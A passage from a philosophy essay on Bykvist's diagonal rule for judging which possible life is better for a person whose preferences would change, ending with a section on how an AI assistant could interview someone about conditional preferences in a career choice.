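Simple addition, however, produces ties in the cases that first raised the problem. In Bykvist's career grid, the Oxford column adds up to 0 + 6 = 6 and the fiddler column to −2 + 8 = 6. In his marriage grid, married life gets −2 + 8 = 6 and single life gets 0 + 6 = 6. Different numbers would break the ties, but simple addition has deeper problems.

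One is whose attitudes to include. A person could logically have infinitely many attitudes to a given life, and for every favourable one there is an equally strong unfavourable one, so they seem to cancel out. Suppose we therefore include only the selves she could actually become. This still lets in selves who have no stake in the comparison:

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
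| If she leads life A | 0 | 20 |
| If she leads life B | 0 | 20 |
| If she leads life C | 50 | 5 |

If A and B are the only lives open to her, B wins by 40 to 0. When C becomes available too, A wins by 50 to 45. But she would still feel nothing for her life in A and love her life in B. Bykvist can't see why the attitudes she would have in C should affect which of the other two lives is better, unless they are more rational, informed or autonomous than those she would have in A and B.

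Leaving out third lives does not help either. In the grid with two rows of −20 and 20, each column adds up to zero, so the life she would detest and the life she would love once again get equal scores. If she led life B, she would love it and have no regrets, and Bykvist sees no reason to lower its score on the grounds that she would have hated it if she had led a different life.

Bricker considers averaging the opinions of all a person's possible selves and rejects it for a similar reason. For every mistake he could have made, he has a possible self who made it. He calls them "a pretty shabby lot" and asks why he should care what they think of his life.

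### Counting what she misses

Other theorists would also judge each life by her feelings while leading it, but they would count her feelings about the lives she missed as well as about her own. In effect, they would combine the numbers in a row. Bykvist examines several versions of this view, some of which he credits to comments by Dennis McKerlie.

The most natural version counts regret. Suppose a person would rate her own life 5 whichever of two lives, A or B, she led. In A she would rank her own life highest, but in B she would rate A 10. It seems plausible that A is better for her, since only in B would she wish she had chosen otherwise. We can score each life by taking her rating of it while leading it and subtracting the amount by which she would then rate the best alternative higher. A scores 5 and B scores 5 − 5 = 0.

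But this again lets irrelevant third lives affect the scores. Suppose that she would feel nothing about A and rate B at 20, whichever of the two she led. On the simple calculation, A scores 0 − 20 = −20 and B scores 20. Now add a blissful life C, which she would rate at 0 if she led A and at 100 if she led B. A still scores −20, but B drops to 20 − 80 = −60. B is now worse than A and a bad life for her, although she would strongly favour it, which contradicts World-Bound Well-Being. This can happen even if neither she nor anyone else could bring C about.

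A smaller deduction for regret would reduce this problem, but Bykvist thinks there should be no deduction at all, because the numbers already reflect regret. Someone may be happy with her career and deeply regret never writing a book, and this regret may well make her life worse. But the grid records her attitude to her whole life, including both the career and the regret. If she gives that life a 5, subtracting something for the regret counts it twice.

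One could say instead that it is bad for her if her preferences go unfulfilled, whether or not she feels regret. If a preference is unfulfilled whenever the preferred option doesn't come about, then even someone who leads the life she ranks above all others has many unfulfilled preferences, such as her preference for her second choice over her third. It would be strange to call her worse off for that. We could count a preference as unfulfilled only if she gets the option she ranks lower. Then the perfect life has no unfulfilled preferences, but Bykvist asks how missing a better life can make someone's life worse if it causes her no regret. She has missed something good, but he denies that the absence of something good is itself bad.

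The same reply applies to counting every life she favours but doesn't lead. If she would love a hundred different lives, she misses ninety-nine of them even when she leads the one she loves most. This would be a strange reason to think she is doing badly.

### The diagonal rule

The numbers that are left are those on the diagonal of the grid, which represent her attitude to each life while she leads it. Bykvist's diagonal rule uses only these. A life is better for her than another if and only if one of five conditions holds:

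1. She would favour it while leading it more than she would favour the other while leading that.
2. She would disfavour it while leading it less than she would disfavour the other while leading that.
3. She would favour it while leading it, and disfavour the other while leading that.
4. She would favour it while leading it, and be indifferent to the other while leading that.
5. She would be indifferent to it while leading it, and disfavour the other while leading that.

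A life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it, bad if she would disfavour it, and neutral if she would be indifferent. For endorsement theorists, the rule compares lives that have the same objective worth.

Applied to the grids for the philosopher, the bachelor and the musician, the rule gives these results:

| | Attitudes on the diagonal | Better life | Condition that holds |
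|---|---|---|---|
| Career case | Oxford 0, fiddler 8 | Fiddler | Favoured against indifferent |
| Marriage case | Married −2, single 6 | Single | Favoured against disfavoured |
| Musician | Pianist 0, teacher 6 | Teacher | Favoured against indifferent |

In the musician's case, the rule gives the same result as World-Bound Well-Being, since the teacher's life is good for her and the pianist's is not. Comparative Endorsement and Dominance are both false on this view, because the teacher's life is better for her even though she would prefer the pianist's whichever life she led.

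The rule also avoids the objections to letting the outcome decide. She would rate the fiddler's life 8 while leading it, whether or not she actually ends up in Sweden, so which life is better doesn't depend on which she leads. She can therefore use the rule without first predicting her choice. It also can't turn out that marriage is better for her but wouldn't have been if she had married. The rule removes the circle too, because it gives each life one place on a single scale.

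It is harder to accept that two lives can be equally good for her even if she would prefer the same one whichever she led. In the simplest grid, the upper row is 10 and 5 and the lower row is 20 and 10. She would prefer the left-hand life in either case, but both numbers on the diagonal are 10, so by Bykvist's rule neither life is better for her. Someone who thinks that unanimous preferences should at least break ties will find this odd. Bykvist can answer that in the right-hand life she would still rate her life at 10 while knowing that she preferred the other one. Whether this is persuasive depends on how strictly we read the grid, since many people have never formed an attitude to their life that takes into account everything they wish had been different.

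### Comparing strengths

In three of the five conditions, her attitudes to the two lives differ in kind, so we only need to know whether she would favour, disfavour or be indifferent to each. All three results in the table are like this. The strength of her attitudes matters only when she would favour both lives or disfavour both. If she would love teaching philosophy and also love playing the fiddle, we have to compare the strength of her feelings across two lives, only one of which she will lead.

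Bykvist notes that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. They may disagree about what makes a comparison true without doubting that it makes sense.

He also offers a definition of favouring in terms of preferences, proposed by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A person is indifferent to something if she is indifferent between it and its negation. She favours anything she prefers to something she is indifferent to, and disfavours anything she ranks below something she is indifferent to. To compare how much she would favour two lives, we then compare two gaps, one between the academic life and something she would be indifferent to as an academic, the other between the fiddler's life and something she would be indifferent to as a fiddler. Comparativists who want to compare the strength of preferences across lives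 must also compare gaps, so Bykvist thinks they have no advantage over him.

These definitions don't quite fit his headache example. Most people prefer having no headache to having one, so by the definition they aren't indifferent to having no headache, yet he says they neither favour nor disfavour it. We can fix this by also counting as neutral anything a person ranks equally with something she is indifferent to. This doesn't affect his argument about gaps, because the neutral point stays where it was.

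### Bricker's earlier version

Bykvist acknowledges that Bricker seems to have suggested a similar principle in 1980. The test Bricker rejected required U<sub>w</sub>(w) to be at least as great as U<sub>w</sub>(v) for every life v open to the person. His own analysis changes one subscript:

U<sub>w</sub>(w) ≥ U<sub>v</sub>(v) for every life v open to her.

Each possible self now rates only the life she leads, and the prudent life is the one with the highest rating. Bricker thinks the two tests are easy to confuse because both fit the informal idea that a prudent person's preferences are better satisfied than they would have been if she had acted otherwise. Those preferences can be the ones she actually has, used throughout the comparison, or the ones she would have in each life.

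Changing the subscript is enough to deal with the slave pill. Bricker now compares the slave's negative rating of his own life with the positive rating the man would give his life if he refused the pill, so taking the pill is the man's least prudent option.

In Bricker's example of the would-be philosopher, the man now hates the idea of country life, and would go on hating it as a taxi driver in New York. If he moved to Wyoming, he would soon prefer cattle to car horns and a rodeo to a symphony, and would be far happier with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker concludes that moving is more prudent. How the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had never gone is irrelevant, and Bykvist draws the same lesson from his own cases.

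Bricker, however, asks which life and which acts are prudent, whereas Bykvist's 2007 article is about which life is better for a person. Bricker needs an extra step to get from lives to acts, because accepting a job does not settle the rest of one's life. He counts an act as ideally prudent if it leaves open the best of the lives still available. So moving to Wyoming could be ideally prudent even if the man will waste the opportunity and end up miserable there. Someone who expects to waste it would need a different kind of advice.

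Bricker also allows a person's attitudes and the length of her life to vary, which Bykvist's simplified grid does not. He averages a person's ratings over time instead of adding them up, and he explains why with the example of a man with incurable cancer. The man thinks, and always will think, that a final year of severe decline has no value. Suppose he would live to 51 with that year and to 50 without it, and that at every moment he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. Adding the yearly ratings gives 5,100 for the longer life and 5,050 for the shorter, which favors the longer life even though he has never preferred it. Averaging them favors the shorter life, 101 to 100.

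Bricker's numbers also differ in meaning from Bykvist's. Bricker introduces them to represent how much a person prefers one possible life to another. Such preferences fix only the gaps between the numbers in a row. If we add 10 to both numbers in the Oxford row of the career grid, she still prefers Oxford by 2, but the diagonal is now 10 against 8 and Oxford becomes the better life. Bricker sees that his analysis needs more than these gaps, so he assumes that we can match the zero points and units of different selves' scales. He relies on the zero point when he says that the slave's life has a negative value, but he doesn't explain what zero stands for. On Bykvist's account, zero is the point of indifference between favouring and disfavouring.

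### The complacency pill

Both versions tell a person to change her preferences if she would then be happier with her life than if she had kept them. Bricker worries that this goes too far. He imagines a pill that makes anyone who takes it completely satisfied with life, whatever happens. A man who has not taken it finds such artificial contentment abhorrent, and always would if he never took it. But if he took it, he would rate his life higher than he would ever have rated a life without it, so on both versions taking it seems prudent.

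If all the man's possible selves could vote on each life, most would presumably vote against the pill, which led Bricker to consider averaging their opinions. After rejecting that method, Bricker argues that the person who exists after the pill might not be the same man. He thinks a sharp enough break in a person's preferences amounts to death, in which case the pill doesn't give the man a better life. He also suspects that personal identity can come in degrees and that a full theory of prudence would have to include those degrees in its calculations.

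This reply is hard to limit to pills. The man who moves to Wyoming and learns to love rodeos has also changed a great deal, and Bricker wants to count his new satisfaction in full. Without a way of measuring degrees of identity, it isn't clear how much change is too much. Bykvist has another possible reply. He assumes that theorists have already filtered out attitudes that are not rational, autonomous or authentic, and this could exclude satisfaction from a pill. But he would then have to explain why it doesn't also exclude satisfaction from moving to a new country.

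The pill example also shows how far the diagonal rule can depart from a conditional preference. Before taking the pill, the man can want not to be artificially contented, even supposing that he comes to love being so. This non-deferring conditional preference carries no weight on Bricker's analysis or Bykvist's.

### Breaking the ties

The diagonal rule settles both cases that deferring conditional preferences left open. It favours Sweden in the career case and the single life in the marriage case.

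Conditional preferences determine how much better one outcome is than another only when you have the same tastes in both. The diagonal rule also determines how outcomes compare when your tastes differ between them, because it uses how much a contented fiddler favours her own life and how much a contented academic favours hers.

The rule also works for someone who has no conditional preferences, such as the philosopher who says she doesn't know what she wants if she comes to prefer fiddling. But she has to predict how she would feel about each life, and if she can't imagine that, she must rely on other people's reports.

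Since Anna and Britt differ only in their present extended preferences, the rule gives the same verdict for both. If both would have the attitudes in Bykvist's career grid, Sweden is better for each of them. Britt will be pleased with this result, but Anna, who rates being a contented academic at 9 and a contented fiddler at 3, will not. On Bykvist's view, her ratings represent how she feels now about lives she has not yet led, so they don't affect which life is better for her.

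If her choice only affects how likely she is to have each taste, we can follow Bricker's suggestion and weight the possible outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose she would rate her own life at 2 as a contented academic, −4 as a restless academic, −2 as a restless fiddler and 8 as a contented fiddler. If she has an 80% chance of preferring Oxford if she goes there, and a 30% chance if she goes to Sweden, the expected values are:

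Oxford: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8

Sweden: 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 8 = 5

Sweden is again better for both Anna and Britt, whereas Anna's present extended preferences favoured Oxford with the same probabilities. But the calculation now depends on exactly how strongly she would favour or disfavour each outcome. Knowing only that she would like one life and dislike another is enough when she is certain how each will turn out, but not when she has only probabilities.

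The diagonal rule can also produce a tie, if Anna would favour both lives equally while leading them. Neither life is then better for her, and she can choose on other grounds without being imprudent. For example, she could go to Oxford because she would rather be an academic who loves her work than a fiddler who loves hers.

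## Objections to Bykvist's rule

### Regret and the unwritten book

The diagonal rule leaves out how a person thinks her life compares with the lives she missed. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie thinks such comparisons matter, and gives the example of a person who is happy with her career but regrets never writing a book. Bykvist replies that her attitude to her whole life already includes the regret, so deducting for it would count it twice.

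This reply works only if her rating covers everything. If someone asks how her life is going, she may think about her work and forget the book. Her answer would then rate only her career, but the rule needs a rating of her whole life. McKerlie's example is a good reason not to use the wrong rating, but it doesn't show that the right one would leave anything out.

McKerlie also suggested that a frustrated preference is bad for a person even if she feels no regret. Bykvist answered that missing something good is not itself bad. Someone could accept this and still use preferences to break ties. On this view, if a person would rate two lives equally while leading them, the better life is the one she would prefer whichever she led. Bykvist admits that such a tie-breaker looks plausible.

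It runs into trouble once there are three lives. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, gives a grid for three periods of one life whose numbers also fit the philosopher's three job offers:

| | Attitude to Oxford | Attitude to Sweden | Attitude to Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she goes to Oxford | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| If she goes to Sweden | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| If she goes to Wyoming | 1 | 3 | 2 |

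Every number on the diagonal is 2, so the three lives tie and she can take any of the jobs. If we use her preferences to break the ties, we get the same circle that made Dominance useless as a guide.

The tie-breaker could instead be the size of her regret, measured by how much higher she would rate her favourite alternative. This avoids the circle, since her regret would be 1 in each life. But, as with the simple deduction for regret, a third life can change the result between the other two. Suppose she would rate her own life at 5 in both Oxford and Sweden. In Sweden she would rate Oxford at 10, but in Oxford she would like nothing better than Oxford, so Oxford wins the tie. Now add a job in Wyoming, which she would rate at 20 if she were in Oxford and at 0 if she were in Sweden. Her regret would be 15 in Oxford and 5 in Sweden, so Sweden wins, although nothing about Oxford or Sweden has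 changed. Leaving ties unbroken seems better than accepting either the circle or this effect of a third life.

### What "favours more" means

Comparing two lives that she would like requires comparing the strength of attitudes she would never hold at the same time. Suppose that as an academic she would be quietly devoted to her work and never think of leaving, and that as a fiddler she would be elated most evenings and think of quitting every winter. It isn't obvious which life she would favour more while living it. She may take more pleasure in the fiddler's life and be more committed to the academic's. Because Bykvist leaves open which kind of response matters most, the rule gives no answer until a theorist chooses one.

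Once the theorist has chosen, the problem of scale remains. The academic and the fiddler share a neutral point, because indifference is the same attitude in both lives, but they may not share a unit. If they don't, we can multiply every number in the fiddler's row by the same positive number and describe her just as accurately. If the diagonal is 10 for Oxford and 8 for Sweden, Oxford is better, but doubling the fiddler's row raises Sweden to 16 and makes it better than Oxford.

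Multiplying ratings by a positive number keeps positive ratings positive, negative ratings negative and zero at zero. So even without a common unit, the rule keeps its verdicts in the career, marriage and musician's cases, where the person's attitudes to the two lives differ in kind (liking, disliking or indifference). But it no longer gives verdicts between two lives she would like, or between two she would dislike. This is a serious loss, because many people have to choose between two careers they would like.

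Bykvist points out that comparativists who refuse to compare the strength of preferences across possible selves can't compare any two lives about which those selves disagree, so their view gives no guidance in the career or marriage case. Also, if a person knows how each life will turn out, the rule requires her to know only which attitude would be stronger, not by how much. She can sometimes be confident that she would adore one life and only mildly like the other. The rule is harder to apply when she would like both lives about as much, or when the attitudes are so different that she has no idea how to compare them.

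### A pill that replaces what you love

The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* quotes and adapts a case of the second kind that Richard Arneson described in 2006. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that would immediately remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He says that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake.

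If we can compare only whether attitudes are positive, neutral or negative, the diagonal rule gives no verdict here either, because Arneson would like his life with or without the pill. The post objects that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident or to stop someone from giving him the pill on purpose.

If we can compare strengths, the rule does give an answer, but many people will like it even less. The post stipulates that Arneson would have a happy and fulfilling life without the pill and an even happier one with it, by every general measure of subjective well-being. He would then favour his life more if he took the pill, so the rule implies that taking it would be better for him. Unlike people in Robert Nozick's experience machine, who have experiences of things that aren't really happening, Arneson would really be watching television and enjoying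 it.

An endorsement theorist can resist this result, because for her the diagonal rule applies only to lives of equal objective worth. She can say that a life of sermons and television is worth less than one of philosophy and family, however much Arneson enjoys it. This reply doesn't work against the post's version of the pill, which makes Arneson fascinated by science, so that he spends his days reading and lives modestly on his savings. This life is respectable, but he has still left Sam and no longer cares. If the pill still seems bad for him, his new pastimes can't be the whole explanation.

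The filter for inauthentic attitudes might exclude both the satisfaction from Bricker's complacency pill and Arneson's new love of reading. It could still allow a love of fiddling, because the pill that makes Arneson love reading bypasses his judgment, whereas people usually come to love the fiddle by playing it and hearing others play. But these verdicts depend on a theory of authenticity that Bykvist doesn't supply.

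One could also accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but deny that he should take it. Following the philosopher Dale Dorsey (2019), the post suggests that Arneson may owe it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour those attachments. A theory could then base his welfare on his preferences without recommending the pill, since his welfare is not his only reason for acting. Similarly, a moral rule against changing people's desires without their consent would explain why nobody may force the pill on him. According to the post, this is unsatisfying. If the pill is better for him, the rule forbids us to do him a favour, and if the rule binds only our own conduct, it gives us no reason to stop someone else from drugging him.

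The forum post instead changes the account of welfare. It defends a "preference-affecting" view, on which satisfying a person's preferences is good but creating new preferences in order to satisfy them is neutral. One version counts only the preferences people have now, and another counts only those they will have whatever we choose. The pill frustrates Arneson's love of Sam, and on either version his new love of reading can't make up for that, because it would exist only if he took the pill. The post still allows that people can be wrong about their own good when they neglect preferences they are going to have anyway, as Fernando might if he gave away part of his pension without considering what he will want in retirement.

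These versions give much worse results in ordinary cases. In the career and marriage grids, no attitude appears in both rows, so the choosers can rely only on their present preferences. The versions also imply that Bricker's would-be philosopher would be making a mistake by moving to Wyoming, although he would be far happier there. The post also describes a compromise in which new satisfactions count but have to exceed the losses by some threshold. In the post's view, this still imposes too much on people.

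Arneson may also have a non-deferring conditional preference about the pill, and want to stay with Sam even supposing that he comes to want only to read. The diagonal rule gives this preference no weight, just as it gives none to the wish not to be artificially contented. We could use such preferences as a test of authenticity, and disregard any later attitude that the person now wants others not to defer to. But a man who despises foreigners may want never to befriend one, even supposing that he would come to enjoy it. If he does befriend one, it would be strange to say that the friendship does him no good because he once disowned the feelings it would give him.

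A wish of this kind can't by itself disqualify a later attitude. The case against the pill depends on how it works and what he would lose, and it would be just as strong if he had never considered what he wanted to happen after taking it. His wish might still be one of the things he wants from his life, and fulfilling it might make his life better. The 2007 grid has no place for such a wish, because the grid assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life.

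Time also matters for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to poor options, as when a woman stops wanting an education because she has no chance of getting one. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one temporal perspective and objectionable from another. If a transformative experience gave her the preference, what she now prefers may be better for her than the alternatives. But from her perspective before that experience, a different transformation might have been better for her.

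A defender of the diagonal rule can accept both claims without making welfare relative to a perspective. The woman who has adapted might hate being at school now, so school would be worse for her. Ten years ago, she could have had a life in which she came to love learning, and she might have favoured it more than she favours this one. The two verdicts differ because they concern different options. However, the rule gives no grounds for criticising an adaptive preference if, in every other life open to her, she would have liked that life less than she likes this one.

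### Youth and old age

In his 2022 paper, Bykvist applies the diagonal idea to changes of attitude within one life. His main example comes from Thomas Nagel. In her youth, a person favours her adventurous life over the quiet one she expects to have later. In old age, she favours the quiet life over the adventures. Bykvist represents her attitudes like this:

| | Attitude to her youth | Attitude to her old age |
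|---|---|---|
| In her youth | 4 | 1 |
| In her old age | 1 | 2 |

Both periods are real parts of the same life, so we can ask which went better for her. Bykvist objects to answering that youth was better relative to her youthful attitudes and old age is better relative to her later ones, because we then couldn't say whether her life was improving or getting worse. His alternative, which he calls diagonalism, compares how much she favours each period while she is living it. Youth gets 4 and old age gets 2, so both are good for her and youth is better.

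His first defence is that something is good for a person at a time only if it engages her then, rather than alienating her or leaving her cold. A period of her life engages her only if she has a positive attitude to it while living through it, and the diagonal numbers record that attitude.

This is a good reason to deny that a youth she hated at the time was good for her, however fondly she remembers it. But it gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't rule out the view that a youth she did enjoy becomes even better because she treasures it later, with the 1 in the lower row adding to the 4.

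Bykvist's other defence is that diagonalism needs no attitudes to periods a person can't imagine. He describes someone who was once too young to grasp what her adult life would be like and is now too old to remember her youth. Two of the four cells in her grid are empty, but the two on the diagonal are filled, so we can still compare the periods. The same is true of possible lives, so L. A. Paul's examples threaten the rule only as a guide to choice, not as an account of what is better for a person.

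### Attitudes that reach across time

Diagonalism implies that a person's well-being during a period doesn't depend on her attitudes to other periods, or on the attitudes she has to that period at other times. Bykvist thinks such attitudes still count towards her lifetime well-being. For example, people want things to happen in a certain order. Bykvist would rather have an intimate relationship that starts badly and ends well than the reverse, and he wants to work hard before receiving gratitude for it.

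He gives three examples of attitudes that should count in this way. A child grows up in adversity, hopes for a fulfilling future and gets one. An author finishes her great work and falls into a coma just before it goes to the publisher. In a case from McKerlie, an artist has everything but is too depressed to endorse her life, and later comes to appreciate what she achieved. Bykvist denies that the child's hope made the childhood less bad, or that the artist's later appreciation makes her depressed years less bad. But he thinks each life as a whole is better because the wish came true or the artist came to see her past in a better light.

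He explains this by saying that the benefit lies in the combination of an attitude and its object. When the two occur at different times, the benefit belongs to the structure of the life, or to both times together, and not to either time alone. He leaves open how much such benefits count compared with a person's attitudes to the period she is living through. Their weight might depend on how long she held the attitude, where it came from, how valuable its object is, and how closely her earlier and later selves are connected.

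This gives Arneson's wish a place. Suppose, to simplify, that his life has two equal halves and that he can take the pill at the midpoint. Without it, he would rate each half at 6 throughout his life. If he takes it, he will rate his later years at 9 while living them and be indifferent to his earlier ones, which he rated at 6. Before the midpoint, he rates the prospect of the years after the pill at −8. Let w be the weight of an attitude to another period, compared with a weight of 1 for an attitude to the present one. If we simply add everything up, the two lives come to:

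No pill: 6 + 6 + w(6 + 6) = 12 + 12w

Pill: 6 + 9 + w(−8 + 0) = 15 − 8w

The pill is better for him only if w, the weight given to his earlier wishes, is below 0.15. So even a modest weight makes the pill a bad idea, although it improves the years that follow. But those wishes can be outweighed. If w is 0.5, a pill that made him rate those years above 16 would still be better for him.

Treating the wish as one consideration among others seems more reasonable than either ignoring it or letting it decide. But Bykvist suggests that earlier attitudes could count for less when the earlier and later selves have little in common. In that case, the more thoroughly a pill changes Arneson, the less his objection to it counts. A theorist who wants the wish to protect him against drastic pills should leave out this factor or give less weight to attitudes that a pill produced.

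### "Better for" and "better off"

Marina Moreno thinks attitudes to other periods also affect how a person is doing at particular times. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, uses her own numbers for Nagel's example:

| | Attitude to her youth | Attitude to her old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her youth | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| In her old age | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Bykvist would use only the 10 and the 7. To show what this leaves out, Moreno replaces the two periods with two objects, a watch and a ring, which the person receives in her youth and keeps all her life. When she is young, she loves the watch (10) and dislikes the ring (−5). When she is old, she dislikes the watch (−3) and loves the ring (7).

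We can add the numbers in the first row to find how well the two objects together suit her while she is young, or add the numbers in the first column to find how good the watch is for her over her whole life. Both questions are sensible, and neither answer makes the other wrong.

A period of life is harder to think about because it plays both roles, as a time at which she has attitudes and as something she has attitudes to. Moreno concludes that the question of how good a period is for her can mean either how well off she is during it, which depends on the row, or how good the period is for her, which depends on the column. The diagonal alone doesn't answer either question. Moreno suggests the terms "better off" and "better for", though she doesn't insist on them. In Moreno's example, youth scores higher on both, by 5 to 4 and by 7 to 2.

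Moreno then explains why the diagonal looks right. Suppose the young person loses the watch and gets the ring only when she is old. The claim that she dislikes the ring in her youth may mean only that she would dislike having it then. Moreno calls this a counterfactual attitude, in a narrower sense than the one that fits the attitude grid, because it concerns how the person would feel about having a thing at a time when she doesn't have it. The claim could also mean that, while young, she minds that she will own a ring in old age.

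If all she would dislike is having the ring now, her two selves don't disagree. The young one doesn't want a ring herself but doesn't mind the old one having one. Moreno's everyday example is someone who loves grapes and knows she will dislike them in old age. She probably doesn't care now whether she gets grapes then. When people are happy to let each of their selves decide about its own time, the diagonal contains everything that matters. Moreno thinks we usually have such cases in mind, and so we wrongly extend the verdict to cases in which the young person minds what happens later.

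This disagreement depends on the distinction between deferring and non-deferring attitudes. A person who doesn't care whether her older self eats grapes can easily defer to her older self's preference. But the Russian nobleman minds now that his older self will want to keep the land, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore such an attitude just because it can only be satisfied in the future.

Bykvist had offered two grids as counterexamples to adding up rows or columns. Moreno replies that each grid has a total that shows the improvement:

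| Attitudes in period 1 | Attitudes in period 2 | Row totals (better off) | Column totals (better for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to period 1, 2 to period 2 | −4 to period 1, 4 to period 2 | 0, then 0 | −6, then 6 |
| −2 to period 1, −4 to period 2 | 2 to period 1, 4 to period 2 | −6, then 6 | 0, then 0 |

In both grids, the person dislikes her life in the first period and likes it in the second, so Bykvist thinks her life has plainly improved. Moreno says that in the first grid she is equally well off in both periods, but the second period is better for her. In the second grid, Moreno says, the two periods are equally good for her, but she is better off in the second period.

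To make the zeros in the first grid believable, Moreno imagines what the two selves might say. The young self says that her own time wasn't worth much but the hope of a better future made life worth living. The old self says that her own time was good but knowing about her past struggles made it only just worth living.

Bykvist's reply to McKerlie works here too. The young person's hope is part of the period she is rating, because she feels it then. If it made her life worth living, she would not rate that period at −2. If −2 is her rating with the hope included, adding 2 for the future counts the hope twice. Likewise, the old person's rating of 4 should already reflect her pain about the past.

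That leaves attitudes whose satisfaction makes no difference to how she feels. Suppose two young women have identical youths and the same hope of a fulfilling career. One gets that career, and the other dies in an accident before hers begins. By the row totals, the first was better off in her youth, even though their youths were identical. Bykvist thinks well-being at a time should depend only on facts about that time. He doesn't rely much on this, since some philosophers reject it, but his view seems more natural here. We can say that the first woman had the better life without saying that she had a better youth.

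One of Moreno's own examples supports the same conclusion. Moreno supposes that you want to spend time with a friend when the friend is worst off, so that you can give the most comfort, and says you should look for the period in which the friend's attitudes are least satisfied. But you would probably look for the period in which your friend felt worst, since a wish that will come true decades later without your friend's knowledge can't cheer her up now.

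Her other example concerns whether to create a person with one life or with the same life plus an extra period, in which the person would have new values. She says that the column total for the extra period gives the difference between the lives. That is only part of the difference, because the new self would also have attitudes to the earlier periods. Suppose that in Moreno's grid the young and old selves each rate the extra period at 1 and the new self rates it at 2. Its column total is 4, so the period is good for the person. But if the new self rates the earlier periods at −6 and −3, the total for the whole life falls from 9 to 4.

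Moreno's view has an advantage in how it handles whole lives. Her row totals and column totals always add up to the same lifetime figure (9 in her grid), whereas Bykvist needs a separate kind of benefit that belongs to no particular time, and he hasn't said how much weight it gets. But Moreno's sum gives a person's attitudes to distant periods as much weight as their attitudes to the life they are living at the time. If Moreno gave the attitudes to distant periods less weight, as Bykvist suggests, the two theories would be closer.

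Her argument doesn't carry over directly to the career and marriage cases. The watch and the ring both exist, and so do youth and old age, so actual events can satisfy or frustrate all of a person's attitudes to them. But in a grid of possible lives, only one life happens. The academic's dislike of fiddling isn't about anything in her life, because in that life she never becomes a fiddler.

The years before the choice are different. If the philosopher now dreads becoming a fiddler and then goes to Sweden anyway, she really has this attitude, and the years she dreads really follow. Moreno would count her dread against how well off she is today and how good those years are for her, while Bykvist would count it against her life as a whole. If she would no longer object to becoming a fiddler on the supposition that she comes to love fiddling, neither has a reason to count it.

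## Whether an AI assistant could elicit conditional preferences

An AI assistant could ask the philosopher what she now wants to happen if she comes to love fiddling. It could also ask how much she would like the fiddler's life while leading it, but her answer would only be a forecast.

The assistant may have better evidence for the forecast than she does, such as reports from academics who changed careers. These reports would be too optimistic if they came only from people who were still playing the fiddle, because they would leave out everyone who gave up.

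Applying the diagonal rule requires a forecast of what a user will want if she moves, but respecting her conditional preferences requires knowing what she now wants to happen if she moves. An assistant that records both answers as "what she wants if she moves" will eventually mistake one for the other.

### An interview about the career case

Suppose the philosopher asks an assistant to help her choose. The assistant starts by asking which job she now wants to have under each preference she might later hold. Its questions have to separate her job from her taste, because almost anyone would say yes to "If you were a fiddler and loved it, would you want to be a fiddler?" So it asks her to imagine that in five years, whichever job she has, she would rather be fiddling, and to say which job she now wants to have at that point. Then it asks the same question for the case where she would rather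 be teaching.

She answers the question about teaching immediately, because she wants to be in Oxford in that case. She says she doesn't know about fiddling. The assistant should accept this, but it can ask what she means. She may have no view because she can't picture the life, as Paul's account of transformative experience would lead us to expect. She may have thought about it and be indifferent between the jobs. Or she may want her later self to decide, whatever that self chooses, which is a deferring preference. A form that offered only the two jobs would record a preference in all three cases.

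Suppose she says that her later self should decide. The assistant then asks whether she now wants to teach even if she stops loving academic life. She may, if she thinks philosophy is more worthwhile than folk music. That ideal would conflict with letting her later self decide, and the assistant should ask which matters more to her.

Her answer may also depend on how her taste changes. She may be willing to defer to a love of fiddling that she acquires by playing with friends, but not to one that comes from a pill or from months of hints by the assistant.

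If she defers in both cases, the assistant still can't recommend a job, because her taste will follow her choice. It therefore has to ask for a ranking across conditions. She says that she would rather be a contented academic than a contented fiddler, and a contented fiddler than a restless academic. To find out by how much, the assistant can offer an imaginary gamble with a two-thirds chance of being a contented academic and a one-third chance of being a restless one. Suppose she is indifferent between this gamble and being a contented fiddler for certain. If a contented academic is worth 9 and a restless academic −9, a contented fiddler is worth:

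2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × (−9) = 3

Anna's numbers favour Oxford. Few people can answer questions about gambles so precisely. But if the philosopher is sure that her taste will follow her job, she can decide just by ranking the two outcomes in which she would be content.

The assistant separately asks how much she expects to like each life, and checks her forecast against other people's experience. Suppose the evidence suggests that she would be lukewarm about life in Oxford but love life in Sweden, as in Bykvist's career grid. The diagonal rule then favours Sweden, while her present ranking of the two contented outcomes favours Oxford. The assistant should tell her both results and explain why they differ, because blending them into a single recommendation would mean choosing a standard of prudence for her without saying so.

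Finally, the assistant should ask again a few weeks later, in different words and without showing her the earlier answers. If a contented fiddler is worth 3 to her in March and 8 in May, her answers aren't firm enough to support conclusions that depend on how much she prefers one life to another. The assistant can also ask again after she has moved. She may then rank the contented fiddler above the contented academic, but this wouldn't show that her earlier answer was mistaken, since her extended preferences may have changed along with her taste.

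### How well people foresee their own change

Predicting one's own future feelings is called affective forecasting. Economists use the term projection bias for the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If the philosopher has this bias, she will underestimate how likely she is to come to love the fiddle, and she may not think about what she would want if she did.

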